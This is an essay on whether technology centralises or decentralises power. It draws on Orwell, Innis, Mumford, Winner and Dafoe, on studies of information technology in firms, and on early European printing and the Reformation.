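# Does technology centralise or decentralise power, and how much depends on human nature?

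## The question and how history can test it

Historians, economists and political theorists have long argued about how new technology affects the distribution of power. Some point to inventions that let ordinary people read, publish or organise without permission, others to inventions that extended the reach of governments and large firms. They also disagree about whether the outcome depends on the technology itself or on the people who own it, use it and make laws about it. Technological determinism is the view that technology shapes society more than society shapes technology. Critics use the label more than supporters do, but the position is a serious one, and much of the argument is about how far it holds.

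### Power, centralisation and the three layers of control

Power here means the ability to decide what others can do, say or know. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), an analysis of AI's place among states, companies and citizens, lists five forms: economic power, which works through markets and supply chains; epistemic power, through research institutions and databases; narrative power, through the media; authoritative power, through law and the governance of organisations; and physical power, through armies, police and critical infrastructure. One invention can spread some of these and concentrate others, so saying only that it "spread power" can be partly wrong. For example, a government might lose control of the news while its police gain a much better record of who talks to whom.

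Centralisation is a shift of control over a system, or over a society through that system, into fewer hands. Decentralisation is the reverse. Both words describe a change, so they need a starting point. A market with five suppliers is more centralised than one with fifty, but less centralised than a monopoly. *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards*, Nottingham's document for engineers who design internet protocols, instead defines centralisation as an end state in which one entity or a small group can exclusively "observe, capture, control, or extract rent from" some function of the internet. (To extract rent is, roughly, to charge people more because they have nowhere else to go.) Whoever holds such a position is a gatekeeper, whom others must go through to reach an audience or use a service. Nottingham distinguishes this from technical centralisation, where the failure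 of a single cable or server can bring everything down. Engineers usually fix that by spreading the work over several machines, but all of those machines can belong to the same owner.

A company could run 500 delivery drones without a control tower. Each drone would plan its route using its own sensors and short messages exchanged with nearby drones. If twenty crashed, the other 480 would divide up the parcels and carry on. The fleet's engineering would be highly decentralised, but the company would still own every drone, choose which neighbourhoods get deliveries and whose parcels fly, and set the prices. It could also ground the whole fleet with one software update. If the town's shopkeepers bought the drones and ran them jointly, they would hold that power instead, and the steering code would not have to change.

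For this reason, it helps to ask three questions about control separately: who owns the equipment, who may use it to speak or, with drones, to send parcels, and who makes the rules. The answers can differ. For example, a state can own a transmitter and let opposition parties broadcast on it, while a printer who owns a press may still need a licence for every book.

Writers on computer networks make similar divisions. *Decentralization* (2025), a survey of people who run the computers behind blockchains, concludes that the useful question is "decentralization of what?" and separates a technical axis from a social one. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, used three axes in a 2017 essay that the Foundation for Economic Education republished, *What does decentralization really mean*. The architectural axis is the number of physical computers in a system, and the political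 axis is the number of people or organisations that control them. The logical axis concerns whether the system behaves as a single object, or whether both halves would keep working if somebody cut it in two. Content delivery networks, which keep copies of web pages on machines in many places, resemble the drone fleet because, as Buterin notes, a single company controls each network. A parliament has the opposite combination, since it meets in one chamber but the people who maintain the chamber gain no substantial power over the votes.

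Mesh networks, discussed in Phenomenal World's *Decentralize What?* (2019), are a closer real parallel to the drones. Their devices pass data directly to one another instead of sending everything through a provider's trunk lines. Guifi, a community mesh with about 35,000 nodes, mostly in Catalonia, treats shared ownership and participation as part of its purpose and prices its service at cost. A Philadelphia startup also ran a mesh, but required users to watch advertisements before they could get online. The two organisations are too different for a controlled comparison, but they show that either a community or a company can own a mesh.

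The layers also help with current arguments. In *Our principles* (2026), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, describes one future in which a few companies control superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and another in which people hold power "in a decentralized way". He favours the second, and proposes to reach it by putting general AI in as many hands as possible and making key decisions through democratic processes. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* objects that this is mainly a promise about access. Altman does not propose a landscape of many competing providers, so OpenAI could remain a central provider and still present itself as a decentralising force. In terms of the layers, more people would speak through the equipment, but its ownership would not change. The promise about democratic decisions does concern the rules,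 but The Decoder finds it unclear how that would work in practice. Altman has since also worried that people frightened of AI escaping human control may accept concentrated control for the sake of safety, as Wheatley reported in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026).

### The rival answers

Optimists argue that technology tends to spread power because it lowers the price of tools that only rich people and officials once had. Early internet enthusiasts, for example, expected it to help people everywhere get around censors and gatekeepers. Karpathy argues more narrowly in *Power to the people* that large language models (the AI systems behind chatbots) have disproportionately benefited ordinary people, whereas most transformative technologies, such as electricity and GPS, began with governments or the military and reached individuals last. This gives only limited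 support to the general claim, because Karpathy presents language models as a reversal of the usual pattern, and because people can benefit greatly from a service without having any say over it.

Others think technology tends to concentrate power. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025), a paper about online organisations that aim to govern themselves democratically, treats the concentration of decision-making as a recurring pattern in history, with examples from imperial Rome and China to scientific publishing today. *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, which introduces a briefing for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argues that automation by AI could lower the value of human labour and empower small groups that command large AI workforces.

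A third camp, which includes theorists such as Lewis Mumford and Langdon Winner, holds that some technologies centralise power and others decentralise it. *Counterweights and Complementarities* (2026) gives a current version of this view. It argues that AI tends towards centralisation because it often needs quantities of data and computing power that large corporations typically control, while blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain without a central bookkeeper, rests on a principle of decentralisation. This contrast offers a mechanism for AI but only a design principle for blockchain, and designs do not always work as intended. Nottingham points out that many cryptocurrencies show considerable concentration in voting or mining power, in the distribution of funds and in the software itself.

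The remaining answer is that people decide whether technology centralises or decentralises power. The Internet Society maintains that "there is no such thing as inherently decentralized technology" and looks to policy and collective action to restore decentralisation in critical parts of the internet. But "people decide" covers two claims that are easy to confuse.

One claim is that human nature mainly determines whether a technology centralises or decentralises power. Human nature here means motives and habits found in most people, such as ambition, imitation, deference and love of convenience. Bodó, Brekke and Hoepman (2021), in *Decentralisation*, cite an observation by economic historians that fits this claim, which is that every participant in a competitive market tries to become a monopolist. If the claim is right, people will use a new technology to pursue ambitions they already had,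 and the result should look much the same across countries.

The other claim is that a country's institutions, meaning its laws, organisations and customs, determine what those motives lead to. *Slaying the Dragon* uses the economist Daron Acemoglu's distinction between inclusive institutions, which distribute power broadly, and extractive ones, which leave power and wealth with a small elite. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) similarly describes the balance of AI's effects as "not predetermined" but dependent on the institutions that govern infrastructure, markets and employment. If this is right, the same technology should have different effects in countries with different institutions.

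A motive that everybody shares cannot, by itself, explain why two countries with the same technology ended up differently, though it might well explain why so many countries ended up alike. Variety between countries is therefore evidence that institutions matter, but it does not show that common motives are weak. The evidence on those motives needs to be weighed separately.

### Why large systems tend to grow larger

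Two economic mechanisms come up in nearly every version of the argument. The first is the network effect, in which a service becomes more useful to each user as more people join it. In a telephone system with *n* users, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible links between pairs. Ten users have 45 possible links and a hundred have 4,950, so a tenfold increase in users produces a 110-fold increase in links. This overstates the gain, because nobody wants to call every other user and most of the links are worth little. Even so, a newcomer choosing between a system with ten users and one with a hundred will probably join the larger, making it still more attractive to the next newcomer.

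This assumes the systems do not connect. Suppose a law or an agreement lets the ten users call the hundred. Everybody then belongs to one network of 110 people with 5,995 possible links, and the small company's customers can reach as many people as the large company's. The network effect is as strong as before, but it no longer favours one owner. Nottingham describes how email began with several providers whose systems worked together, and how large websites later used network effects, along with legal barriers to interoperability, to dominate social networking and online marketplaces.

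Economies of scale exist when the cost per unit falls as output grows, usually because more units share a large fixed cost. Suppose a product costs $10,000 to develop and then $5 for each copy. A producer with 1,000 buyers can cover its costs by charging $15, but a rival with 10 buyers would have to charge $1,005, and few such rivals would survive. If development cost only $100, the large producer would break even at $5.10 and the small one at $15, and better service or local knowledge might make up for the difference.

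A technology's effect on power depends a good deal on which cost it lowers. An invention that makes it cheaper to start up helps small producers, while one that makes each copy cheap but the first very expensive favours large producers, even as it makes the product widely affordable. The result is often many users and few makers, which people on both sides of the argument can cite.

Neither mechanism depends on bad intent. Nottingham acknowledges that savings from scale can bring users lower prices and better quality, and can make possible a service that nobody could run at a smaller size. Bodó and colleagues add that central intermediaries arose because they are useful for coordinating people, enforcing rules and correcting failures. People who help run a distributed network have to supply equipment, attention and time, so handing those burdens to a central provider is often reasonable as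 long as the provider seems unlikely to fail.

### Two tests

History offers two kinds of comparison that can separate the rival answers. The change-of-control test holds the technology fixed and changes who controls it: the same kind of transmitter under a new owner, say, or the same network under a new law. If the outcome changes, the technology alone did not settle it. The change-of-technology test holds the society fixed and changes the technology. If the outcome changes there, technology matters, whatever else does. In their pure forms the answers make these predictions:

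| Answer | Same technology, new control | Same society, new technology |
|---|---|---|
| Technology spreads power | Power still spreads | Power spreads further |
| Technology concentrates power | Power still concentrates | Power concentrates further |
| Different technologies pull different ways | The outcome stays the same | The outcome depends on the technology |
| Common human motives decide | New controllers behave like the old ones | The old pattern returns |
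| Institutions decide | The outcome changes | The outcome changes little |

Hardly anyone holds these views in pure form, and a mixed result is likely. The table is useful mainly because it shows where one test is not enough. For example, a monopoly that survives a change of owner fits equally well with the view that the technology concentrates power and the view that ambition does. Distinguishing between them requires a case where the technology changed, or a place where people with the same ambitions used a different technology.

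In practice, a technology's effect on power is hard to isolate because other conditions seldom stay fixed. Control of a broadcasting system, for example, often changes hands in a war or a revolution, when much else is changing too. Societies also choose their technologies. If a country with a strong central government adopts a centralised network, the government may have shaped the network, rather than the network having centralised the government.

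Simple before-and-after comparisons are especially weak evidence, because other things may change over the same period. Suppose a radio station opens and election turnout in the villages around it rises from 40 to 55 per cent. In otherwise similar villages, where a ridge blocks the signal, turnout rises from 40 to 52 per cent over the same years. Something else, perhaps new roads or a closely fought election, then accounts for 12 of the 15 points, and the radio for about 3.

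Because the ridge blocked the signal to some villages, this is a natural experiment, meaning a study that uses a difference nobody arranged for research. The ridge determined who could listen, rather than the station's owner or the villagers' politics. The comparison would still be misleading if the villages behind the ridge were also poorer, or if their turnout had already been rising more slowly, so a careful researcher checks what the two groups looked like before the station opened. The measured gap also understates the radio's effect when listeners repeat what they heard to relatives across the ridge.

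The answer a before-and-after story gives also depends on when the story stops. The early web was widely seen as a decentralising force, and Nottingham observes that its potential for centralisation became apparent only once large websites dominated. A historian writing in the late 1990s and one writing twenty years later could reach opposite verdicts on it. *From ideology to design*, a study of how organisations govern their information systems, finds repeated shifts in control but no steady progress towards centralisation or decentralisation, so a short stretch of such a history can look like a trend in either direction.

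Natural experiments are best at measuring what exposure to a technology did in one place over a few years. Comparing villages across the ridge can show how hearing the station affected turnout, but every village in range heard the same station under the same owner, so it cannot show what a different owner would have broadcast. Studying the effect of ownership requires comparing whole countries, or one country before and after a change in the law. Those comparisons are fewer and less precise, but many of the largest questions about power depend on them.

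## Arguments that a technology has a political tendency of its own

Several twentieth-century writers held that a technology can favour centralised or decentralised power regardless of who controls it. They disagreed about whether this depends on the technology's price, its weight, or the size of the organisation needed to run it. Identifying the feature matters because it makes it possible to predict a technology's effect, rather than call it centralising only after a monopoly has appeared.

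### Price, weight and scale

In October 1945, two months after the bombing of Hiroshima, George Orwell argued in *You and the Atom Bomb* that, as a general rule with some exceptions, despotism is likely when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and "the common people have a chance" when it is cheap and simple. He called tanks, battleships and bombing planes inherently tyrannical, and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades inherently democratic.

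The reasoning depends on who can get hold of the weapon. Workshops almost anywhere could produce a flintlock musket, and Orwell thought it had made the American and French revolutions possible. The later breech-loading rifle was more complex, but scores of countries could make it and smugglers could move it easily, so Boers, Bulgarians and Moroccans could fight much richer states. Very few states could build fleets of bombers. By Orwell's count, five could wage war on the grand scale in 1939 and only three in 1945. He expected the owners of the atomic bomb to avoid using it on one another and to threaten people who could not retaliate, in a permanent "cold war". He thought a bomb as cheap as a bicycle might have ended the centralised police state or plunged everyone back into barbarism.

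Orwell was largely right about the great powers. But he also feared that the bomb would leave subject peoples powerless to revolt, and within about thirty years most European colonies in Asia and Africa had become independent. In Algeria and Vietnam, lightly armed movements outlasted states that had nuclear weapons. Orwell's rule could still hold if the rifle counted as the dominant weapon in those wars, but then "dominant" would mean little more than "on the winning side". The musket also fits his rule poorly, since Frederick the Great's soldiers carried it as well as George Washington's. *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war* (2019) warns that military historians can slip into deterministic explanations without noticing. Looking only at weapons may also miss the larger changes. *Engines of Power*, by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, argues that the most profound military effects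 came from general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer.

The Canadian economic historian Harold Innis argued in *Empire and Communications* (1950) and *The Bias of Communication* (1951) that light writing materials, such as papyrus and paper, favour central administration because officials in a capital can send orders on them over long distances. Heavy or durable materials, such as stone, clay and parchment, favour local authority and long-lasting institutions, especially religious ones. Supply also mattered. Papyrus came mainly from the Nile delta, where a government could control it, while people could make parchment wherever they kept sheep or calves, as monasteries did all over Europe.

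Innis wanted a balance between light and durable media. He thought a state relying on light media could govern a wide territory but had trouble lasting, while one relying on durable media could keep its traditions but had trouble holding distant provinces. He believed large empires were stable when one medium offset the bias of another. In Byzantium, for example, the imperial bureaucracy used papyrus while the church hierarchy used parchment. If Innis is right, a new medium's effect depends on which media a society already uses, and the same invention could stabilise one state and destabilise another. But the evidence fits the theory only loosely. The kings of Ur ran a highly centralised bureaucracy on clay tablets about four thousand years ago, which is hard to reconcile with clay's supposed bias.

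Lewis Mumford, the American historian of cities and technology, distinguished two kinds of technology by scale. His essay *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics* (1964) traces both from the late Stone Age to the present. Democratic technics are small, rely mainly on human skill and animal energy, and remain under the control of the farmer or craftsman using them. Authoritarian technics began with the early kings who organised thousands of labourers, soldiers and scribes to build canals and pyramids, and continue in nuclear weapons and large automated systems. Mumford called the authoritarian kind immensely powerful but unstable, and the democratic kind weak but durable.

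Mumford also offered a reason why free people accept authoritarian technics. The system gives them what he called a bribe, a generous share of food, goods, transport and entertainment, provided they ask for nothing it does not supply. This claim is about people as much as machines, and it could be tested. His division of technologies into authoritarian and democratic is harder to test, because it depends partly on who directs the work. If a technology counts as democratic only when its users control it, the finding that democratic technologies leave users in control is true by definition.

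Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was more hopeful about large electronic systems. In *Technologies of Freedom* (1983) he argued that freedom does well when the means of communication are dispersed and easy to obtain, as printing presses and microcomputers are, and that central control is more likely when they are scarce. Electronic channels were becoming plentiful, so he expected them to favour freedom. But American law treated each medium differently. Publishers had strong constitutional protection, telephone companies had to carry everybody's messages, and broadcasters needed a government licence. Pool worried that as print, calls and television moved onto the same electronic networks, officials might extend the broadcasters' rules to all of them. He therefore thought that technology had a political tendency but that a government could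 override it. He gave less weight to the chance that private owners would override it, as in the pattern that the legal scholar Tim Wu later called the Cycle, in which information industries start open and end up closed.

### Winner's two claims and the Long Island bridges

The political theorist Langdon Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1986) separated claims that these writers tended to conflate. Winner rejected "naive technological determinism", the idea that technology develops by an internal dynamic and then moulds society to fit. But he also thought the usual corrective, which looks for the social forces behind each device, goes too far, because taken literally it implies that the devices themselves make no difference.

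Winner's strong claim is that some technologies require a particular kind of authority. His clearest case was the atomic bomb, which he thought people could keep safely only under a centralised and rigid chain of command. His weak claim is that some technologies are highly compatible with one kind of authority without requiring it. Advocates of solar power, for example, said that it suited a decentralised society because households and towns could run their own equipment. They can, but a national utility can also own large solar farms. A single good counterexample would refute the strong claim about a given technology, but testing the weak claim takes a comparison of many cases because it can be true despite many exceptions.

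Friedrich Engels had made the strong claim about factories in the 1870s, in a dispute with anarchists that Winner discusses. He argued that everybody in a cotton mill has to work the same hours because one steam engine drives all the machines, so somebody has to set the hours and the rest have to obey. But he allowed that the workers might set them by majority vote. His argument therefore supports a need for binding decisions but leaves open who should make them.

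Winner also described technologies that become political through their design. His best-known example comes from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Robert Moses, who directed much of New York's public building from the 1920s. According to this account, Moses built some two hundred overpasses on Long Island too low for buses. Poor and black New Yorkers, who often depended on buses, would have found it hard to reach his park at Jones Beach.

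Bernward Joerges, a German sociologist, disputed the story in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999). American parkways already banned buses and lorries, so Moses did not need low bridges to keep them out, and buses could reach the beaches by other roads. Joerges concluded that the power lay in the authority behind the structures rather than in their shape. Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper, writing in the same journal, likened the story to an urban legend. In 2017 Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning, compared Moses's Southern State Parkway with older parkways near New York. Its overpasses averaged about 108 inches of clearance, against 122 and 123 on two of the others. The difference fits Caro's account but cannot establish what Moses intended.

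Even if Joerges is right about the bus ban, low bridges are harder to reverse than a ban. A legislature could repeal the ban quickly, but raising two hundred overpasses would take years and a great deal of money, so the bridges would keep blocking buses for years after a new government dropped the policy. In this modest sense, a technology can have politics whatever Moses's motives were.

The effect of Winner's tomato harvester did not depend on anybody's motives either. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that cost more than $50,000, which only large growers could afford because they could spread the cost over more tomatoes. As a result, the number of Californian growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, although total production rose. The law also contributed, because in 1964, just as the machine was becoming practical, Congress ended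 the programme that brought in Mexican farm labourers. Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026), in *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?*, complain that philosophers have since concentrated too much on single objects and their immediate effects. The harvester partly supports this complaint, because its effect depended on farm sizes, credit and labour law together.

### How competition narrows choice

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later joined Google DeepMind, argued in 2015 that people can often refuse a technology that brings a kind of authority they dislike, but only for a while. He called his explanation military–economic adaptationism.

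In this argument, each society is at first free to adopt, alter or ignore a new technology. Suppose one country adopts it and its economy grows at 3 per cent a year, while an equally rich neighbour refuses and grows at 2 per cent. After seventy years the first economy will be about twice the size of the second. It can pay for a larger army, buy up the neighbour's industries or attract its workers. The neighbour must copy the technology or fall further behind. Other governments can see this happening, and many will copy the technology before anybody threatens them. In the end most of the surviving societies use it, including some that would have preferred a world without it.

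Some historians had said that technology only opens a door, but Dafoe replied in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". Such competition could explain why some changes spread even though they made many people worse off. Dafoe gives the example of farming, after which the median person's health and welfare probably declined.

Dafoe's main case is Japan. The Tokugawa rulers, who governed for about 250 years, brought gunmaking under central control and paid gunmakers not to make guns. Lords kept arsenals and farmers used guns against animals, so Dafoe overstates the case when he says the country lost the technology, but Japan did fall far behind Western armies. In 1853 Commodore Perry arrived with American steamships, demonstrated their cannon and promised to come back with more. Within fifteen years a revolution had overthrown the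 regime, and the new government set out to learn as much Western industrial technology as it could. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, added that the sea probably let Japan make this choice for two centuries, and that a country on the Asian steppe would have had much less time.

A British case is closer to the question of centralisation. Drawing on the historian Thomas Hughes, Dafoe describes how Britain kept many small, local electricity systems, which suited its tradition of local government. The arrangement lasted until the pressure of war made its cost excessive, and the country moved to a national grid. (Dafoe dated the change to the Second World War in the interview, but Parliament set up the body that built the grid in 1926, after the First.)

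Competition rewards whatever works, however, which at another time might be a militia with cheap rifles. Dafoe's mechanism explains why societies come to resemble one another, but it predicts greater centralisation only when combined with an argument like Orwell's or Innis's about why centralised societies perform better.

Dafoe expects the mechanism to be strongest over long periods and across whole societies, where rivals compete hard and the technology gives its users a large advantage. Over a few years, or within one organisation, people's ideas and bargains can matter more. Societies protected from rivals also have more room to choose. Wiblin pointed out that Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, so fear of invasion has little influence on how it plans housing. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era.

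Social constructivists, who study how particular inventions took shape, are sceptical of the whole approach. In the histories of the bicycle and the aeroplane, they find people with competing designs and interests, many dead ends, and no separate force called technology. They can make a similar objection to Dafoe's version, because people also arrange competition. Governments decide which neighbours count as threats, and treaties and regulations can make rivalry milder. Dafoe grants part of this. If leaders adopt a technology because they fear a war that never comes, a historian could equally well explain the decision by an ideology of military greatness. Constructivists also worry that talk of inevitability discourages citizens from trying to change anything. Dafoe answers that citizens will waste their effort if they misjudge what can be changed.

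Dafoe thinks much of the disagreement arises because scholars study different timescales. Those who study daily decisions usually reach constructivist conclusions, and those who study centuries usually reach determinist ones. He compares the determinists to somebody who noticed that the tides follow the Moon before anyone could explain why. The comparison is fair up to a point, but a pattern in the tides can be checked twice a day, while there is only one history of civilisation to check.

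Some statistical evidence supports the step from competition between states to the adoption of technology. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that states adopt new technology partly to avoid attack or coercion by other states. According to Poliscidata's summary, countries adopted technologies faster when power was spread more widely among states and competition was therefore stronger, and the changes in power came before the changes in adoption. This evidence does not show how the adopted technologies then affected power inside each country.

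### Information and communication inside firms

Firms are a better place to measure that, because there are thousands of them, they buy different technologies, and researchers can ask who makes which decisions. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2014) starts from two jobs that changed in opposite directions. A century ago an ambassador could decide on matters of war and peace because asking the government at home took too long. Now the ministry can give instructions at once, and the ambassador decides little. Nurses can now diagnose and treat many complaints that once needed a doctor, because they can easily get the information they need.

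Their explanation is that every organisation has to choose between knowing and asking. An employee can learn how to handle a type of problem, which has a cost, or pass the problem up to a superior, which takes up the superior's time. It makes sense to learn the common problems and ask about the rare ones. In a simplified form of the model, the best dividing line is where

*a* = *h* × *f*

Here *a* is the cost of learning to handle one more type of problem, *h* is the cost of asking about it once, and *f* is how often it comes up. Employees should handle every type for which *f* is greater than *a*/*h*. If learning gets cheaper, *a*/*h* falls and employees make more decisions themselves. Cheaper asking raises *a*/*h*, so more decisions move up to their superiors.

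Bloom and colleagues use the setting of a factory that makes car exhausts. Suppose a supplier of filters fails to deliver about four times a year, and somebody has to decide which customers will wait. It would cost $600 a year for the factory's manager to keep track of stocks, orders and alternative suppliers, and $100 each time to consult headquarters. Keeping track is cheaper only if deliveries fail more than six times a year, so she asks headquarters. The company then installs a database that shows all this information on one screen, which cuts the cost of keeping track to $200 a year. The threshold falls to two failures a year, and she makes the decision herself. Next, the company installs a fast private network, which cuts the cost of consulting headquarters to $25 each time. The threshold rises to eight, and the decision goes back to headquarters. The manager's abilities and ambitions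 stay the same throughout, as does the company's owner.

Other theories lead to different predictions, which makes the idea testable:

| Explanation | Cheaper information | Cheaper communication |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing versus asking | Decisions move down | Decisions move up |
| Units can coordinate without headquarters | Decisions move down | Decisions move down |
| Headquarters can see more for itself | Decisions move up | Decisions move up |
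| Machines take over routine tasks | Workers decide less | No clear prediction |

To test them, Bloom and colleagues used telephone interviews with plant managers from the summer of 2006 and matched them with records of the firms' software and networks. The main sample covered 950 manufacturing firms in the United States, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Portugal, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The managers did not know that the interviewers were scoring their answers, and the interviewers did not know how well the firms were doing. The interviewers measured the managers' autonomy with four questions about how much the managers could invest without permission and who really decided on hiring, new products, and sales and marketing.

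For managers, the information technology was enterprise resource planning (ERP), the kind of database in the exhaust example. For production workers, it was software for computer-assisted design and manufacturing. The communication technology was an intranet, which the researchers detected through leased lines and similar data links between sites. ERP might also carry instructions, so in a separate survey, IT managers at 431 German and Polish firms rated its uses on a five-point scale. They gave an average of 3.8 to supplying top managers with information and 2.8 to passing instructions down from them.

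After controlling for other differences between firms, plant managers had 0.19 standard deviations more autonomy where the firm had ERP and 0.19 less where it had an intranet. Workers were about 10 percentage points more likely to control both the pace of work and the allocation of tasks where firms had the design and manufacturing software. This is a large difference, given that workers had such control in under 8 per cent of firms, but only about 3 per cent of plants used the software. Workers also had less autonomy where the firm had an intranet, though the main estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. The number of computers per employee made no clear difference to managers' autonomy, as one would expect if computers make it easier both to find information and to ask others.

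These are correlations, and a firm that already trusts its plant managers might be more willing to buy them a good database. The researchers therefore looked for influences on adoption that had nothing to do with trust. Firms closer to Walldorf, the German town where the leading ERP company, SAP, is based, were more likely to have ERP. Industries that rely heavily on intranets used them less in countries where leased lines were expensive. Both comparisons gave effects in the same direction as before, but about ten or more times as large, and the ERP comparison used only 161 firms. The researchers acknowledge that distance and line prices predicted adoption less well than they would have liked. The results are therefore better evidence for the direction of the effects than for their size.

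The ordinary estimates suggest modest effects. A 20-percentage-point rise in the share of firms with ERP would go with an increase of about 0.04 standard deviations in managers' autonomy. Local customs also matter, since earlier work by three of the same researchers found that plant managers had more autonomy where trust was higher. But the effects of ERP and intranets changed little when the team compared firms within the same regions. So a technology can have a measurable tendency of its own even where culture also affects who decides.

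In these firms, the right to make certain decisions moved away from headquarters, but headquarters could take it back. The owners had also chosen the software. In American local government, researchers found that computers tended to strengthen the officials already in charge.

Generative AI makes it much easier to find things out, so we might expect it to move decisions down the hierarchy, as ERP did. *How AI Is Redefining Managerial Roles*, from the American Association for Physician Leadership, describes a study of programmers by Manuel Hoffmann and his team. Those who used Copilot, an AI coding assistant, were less likely to ask managers or peers for help, and worked in smaller groups on nearly all activities. This resembles the nurse's story, but asking for less help is only part of having authority. A programmer who no longer needs help with the code may still have no say over which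 product to build.

AI can also make communication easier, for example by condensing reports from a hundred plants into a page for the chief executive, which should move decisions up the hierarchy. It can make some decisions itself, too. Sebastian, Weill and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, call the division of decisions between people and AI one of the biggest challenges companies face, and give hiring as an example. If headquarters sets the rules for an AI system that screens applicants, the plant manager loses influence over hiring even though nobody at headquarters looks at the applications. The choice between knowing an answer and asking for it does not cover that case well. Early findings may also not last, since, as *Skill Deprioritization* notes, firms usually have to reorganise before they get the full benefit of a general-purpose technology.

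## Printing in Europe and the Ottoman Empire

The printing press was not easy to obtain in its first century, although Ithiel de Sola Pool counted it among the dispersed, easily obtained tools that favour freedom. Johannes Gutenberg and his partners founded the first European business to print with movable metal type in Mainz, Germany, around 1450. More than 110 presses were running in western Europe by 1480, but opening one took a great deal of money, and in the sixteenth century about 40 per cent of cities with printing had only one firm.

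### What became cheap and what stayed expensive

A scribe has to write out every copy of a book, whereas a printer does much of the work once, by setting the type, and can then print hundreds of copies. *New Media and Market Structure* (Dittmar and Seabold, 2017) gives an example from Italy in the 1480s. A good scribe charged about one florin to copy twenty pages. The Ripoli press spent three florins to typeset every twenty pages of Plato's dialogues and then printed almost 1,000 copies. Typesetting therefore cost about a three-hundredth of a scribe's fee per copy, although the printer also had to pay for paper and for working the press.

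Other costs stayed high. In the mid-1500s a full set of printing equipment cost as much as a skilled worker earned in four to ten years, and the method of casting type remained partly secret until about 1540. Printers had to buy expensive paper for a whole edition before they sold any copies. Books were heavy to carry by road and easily got wet on boats, so people often had a text reprinted in another city instead of sending copies there. This sheltered each city's printers from outside competition.

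Early printers also misjudged their market, with too many producing the same few texts, and unsold copies piled up. *Print and the Reformation* describes how the trade retreated to the major commercial cities, where publishers could find investors, and came to depend more on the church and the state as customers. Economies of scale thus favoured printers with capital.

Book prices nevertheless fell for over a century. In an article for LSE, the same two economists estimated that prices fell by 2.4 per cent a year, or 1.7 per cent after allowing for changes in content, illustration and format. Over a hundred years, those rates would reduce a price by about 91 and 82 per cent respectively.

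Some other figures make the change look more sudden than it was. History of Information's *Printing Decreased the Costs of Books by 80%* quotes an Italian bishop, Giovanni Andrea Bussi, who told the pope in 1468 that prices had dropped by 80 per cent. Bussi was chief editor of a printing house in Rome, which published the remark in one of its own books, so it was partly an advertisement. Dittmar (2019), in *The Economic Origins of Modern Science*, writes that a book often cost a year's wages in 1460 and less than a day's wages by the mid-1500s. This fall of more than 99 per cent is too large for the annual rates to explain, and the figures probably compare big early volumes with small later ones.

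### Competition between printers

To test whether cheap copying spread new ideas no matter who owned the presses, Dittmar and Seabold compared cities with the same technology but different numbers of printing firms. They gathered records of more than 295,000 books and pamphlets printed in over 200 European cities between 1454 and 1600, and identified the firms from the names on the books.

A simple comparison of cities would be misleading, because a rich or curious city might attract more printers and also be more open to new ideas. *New media, competition and growth* (2015) therefore used printers' deaths as a natural experiment in competition, since their timing had little to do with local tastes. These deaths weakened established firms and ended agreements not to compete, which gave newcomers a chance. In 1480, for example, the two largest printers in Venice, Nicholas Jenson and Johannes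 de Colonia, merged their operations with those of several smaller firms, but both men died within a year and the syndicate broke up. The paper found that after a printer died, that printer's firm usually printed much less, while the city as a whole printed more.

When one more firm entered a city's market, book prices there fell by 25 per cent. The fall was larger when a monopoly ended. Within the same city and decade, about 2.4 more publications appeared in years with at least two active firms than in years with one.

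Competition also affected what people could read. In October 1517 Martin Luther, a professor in the small town of Wittenberg, circulated his theses against corruption in the Catholic Church, and printers in several German cities soon published them. To trace the religious dispute through thousands of pamphlets, many by obscure authors, Dittmar and Seabold trained a statistical model on the titles of works by 459 authors whose religion was known. Titles were long enough to include much doctrine, and the model identified an author's side correctly 86 per cent of the time.

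German-speaking cities with two or more printing firms in the decade before 1517 printed about 200 more Protestant works by 1554 than otherwise similar cities with one. Estimates that use printers' deaths to isolate the effect of competition suggest that each extra firm made a city 13 to 18 percentage points more likely to pass a given level of Protestant output, such as 25 or 50 works. For Catholic works, the ordinary comparisons mostly show no effect, but some of those based on deaths show an increase, so competition may have stimulated both Protestant and Catholic printing.

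One likely reason is how printers earned their living. City councils were at first hostile to Luther, and they usually gave their official printing to a single firm. A monopolist who printed Luther could lose that work, and the council might invite a rival to town. In cities with several firms, those without the council's business had less to lose and needed something to sell. In Basel, where printers had specialised in scholarly Latin, Adam Petri saw the unmet demand for Protestant books and came to dominate the local market in them. Printers' own convictions often mattered little: one in Erfurt published both Luther and the papal decree condemning him, and in Strasbourg even a committed Catholic printed Protestant works.

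These books were associated with changes in the law. Among 191 cities, those with one standard deviation more Protestant printing in 1518–1521 were 6 to 9 percentage points more likely to pass a Reformation law by 1554. Such laws reformed church services, set up public schools and expanded welfare. Comparisons of neighbouring cities gave similar estimates, though some were imprecise. *New media and competition* (Dittmar and Seabold, 2019) reports that the relationship also holds when estimated using printers' deaths. An earlier version, *Media, markets and institutional change* (2015), found that competition mattered most where city governments had the least legal independence from feudal lords. Competition between printers may have partly made up for the lack of political freedom.

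The press had a similar effect on commercial knowledge. Merchants in northern Italy had developed double-entry bookkeeping and ways of paying without cash by the 1300s, but these methods spread slowly until printers began to sell manuals. Cities that printed more of these manuals grew faster in the sixteenth century, while printing other kinds of books made no clear difference. In German-speaking cities, competition among printers of the manuals also led to more people becoming notable in middle-class occupations, but not in the church or the nobility.

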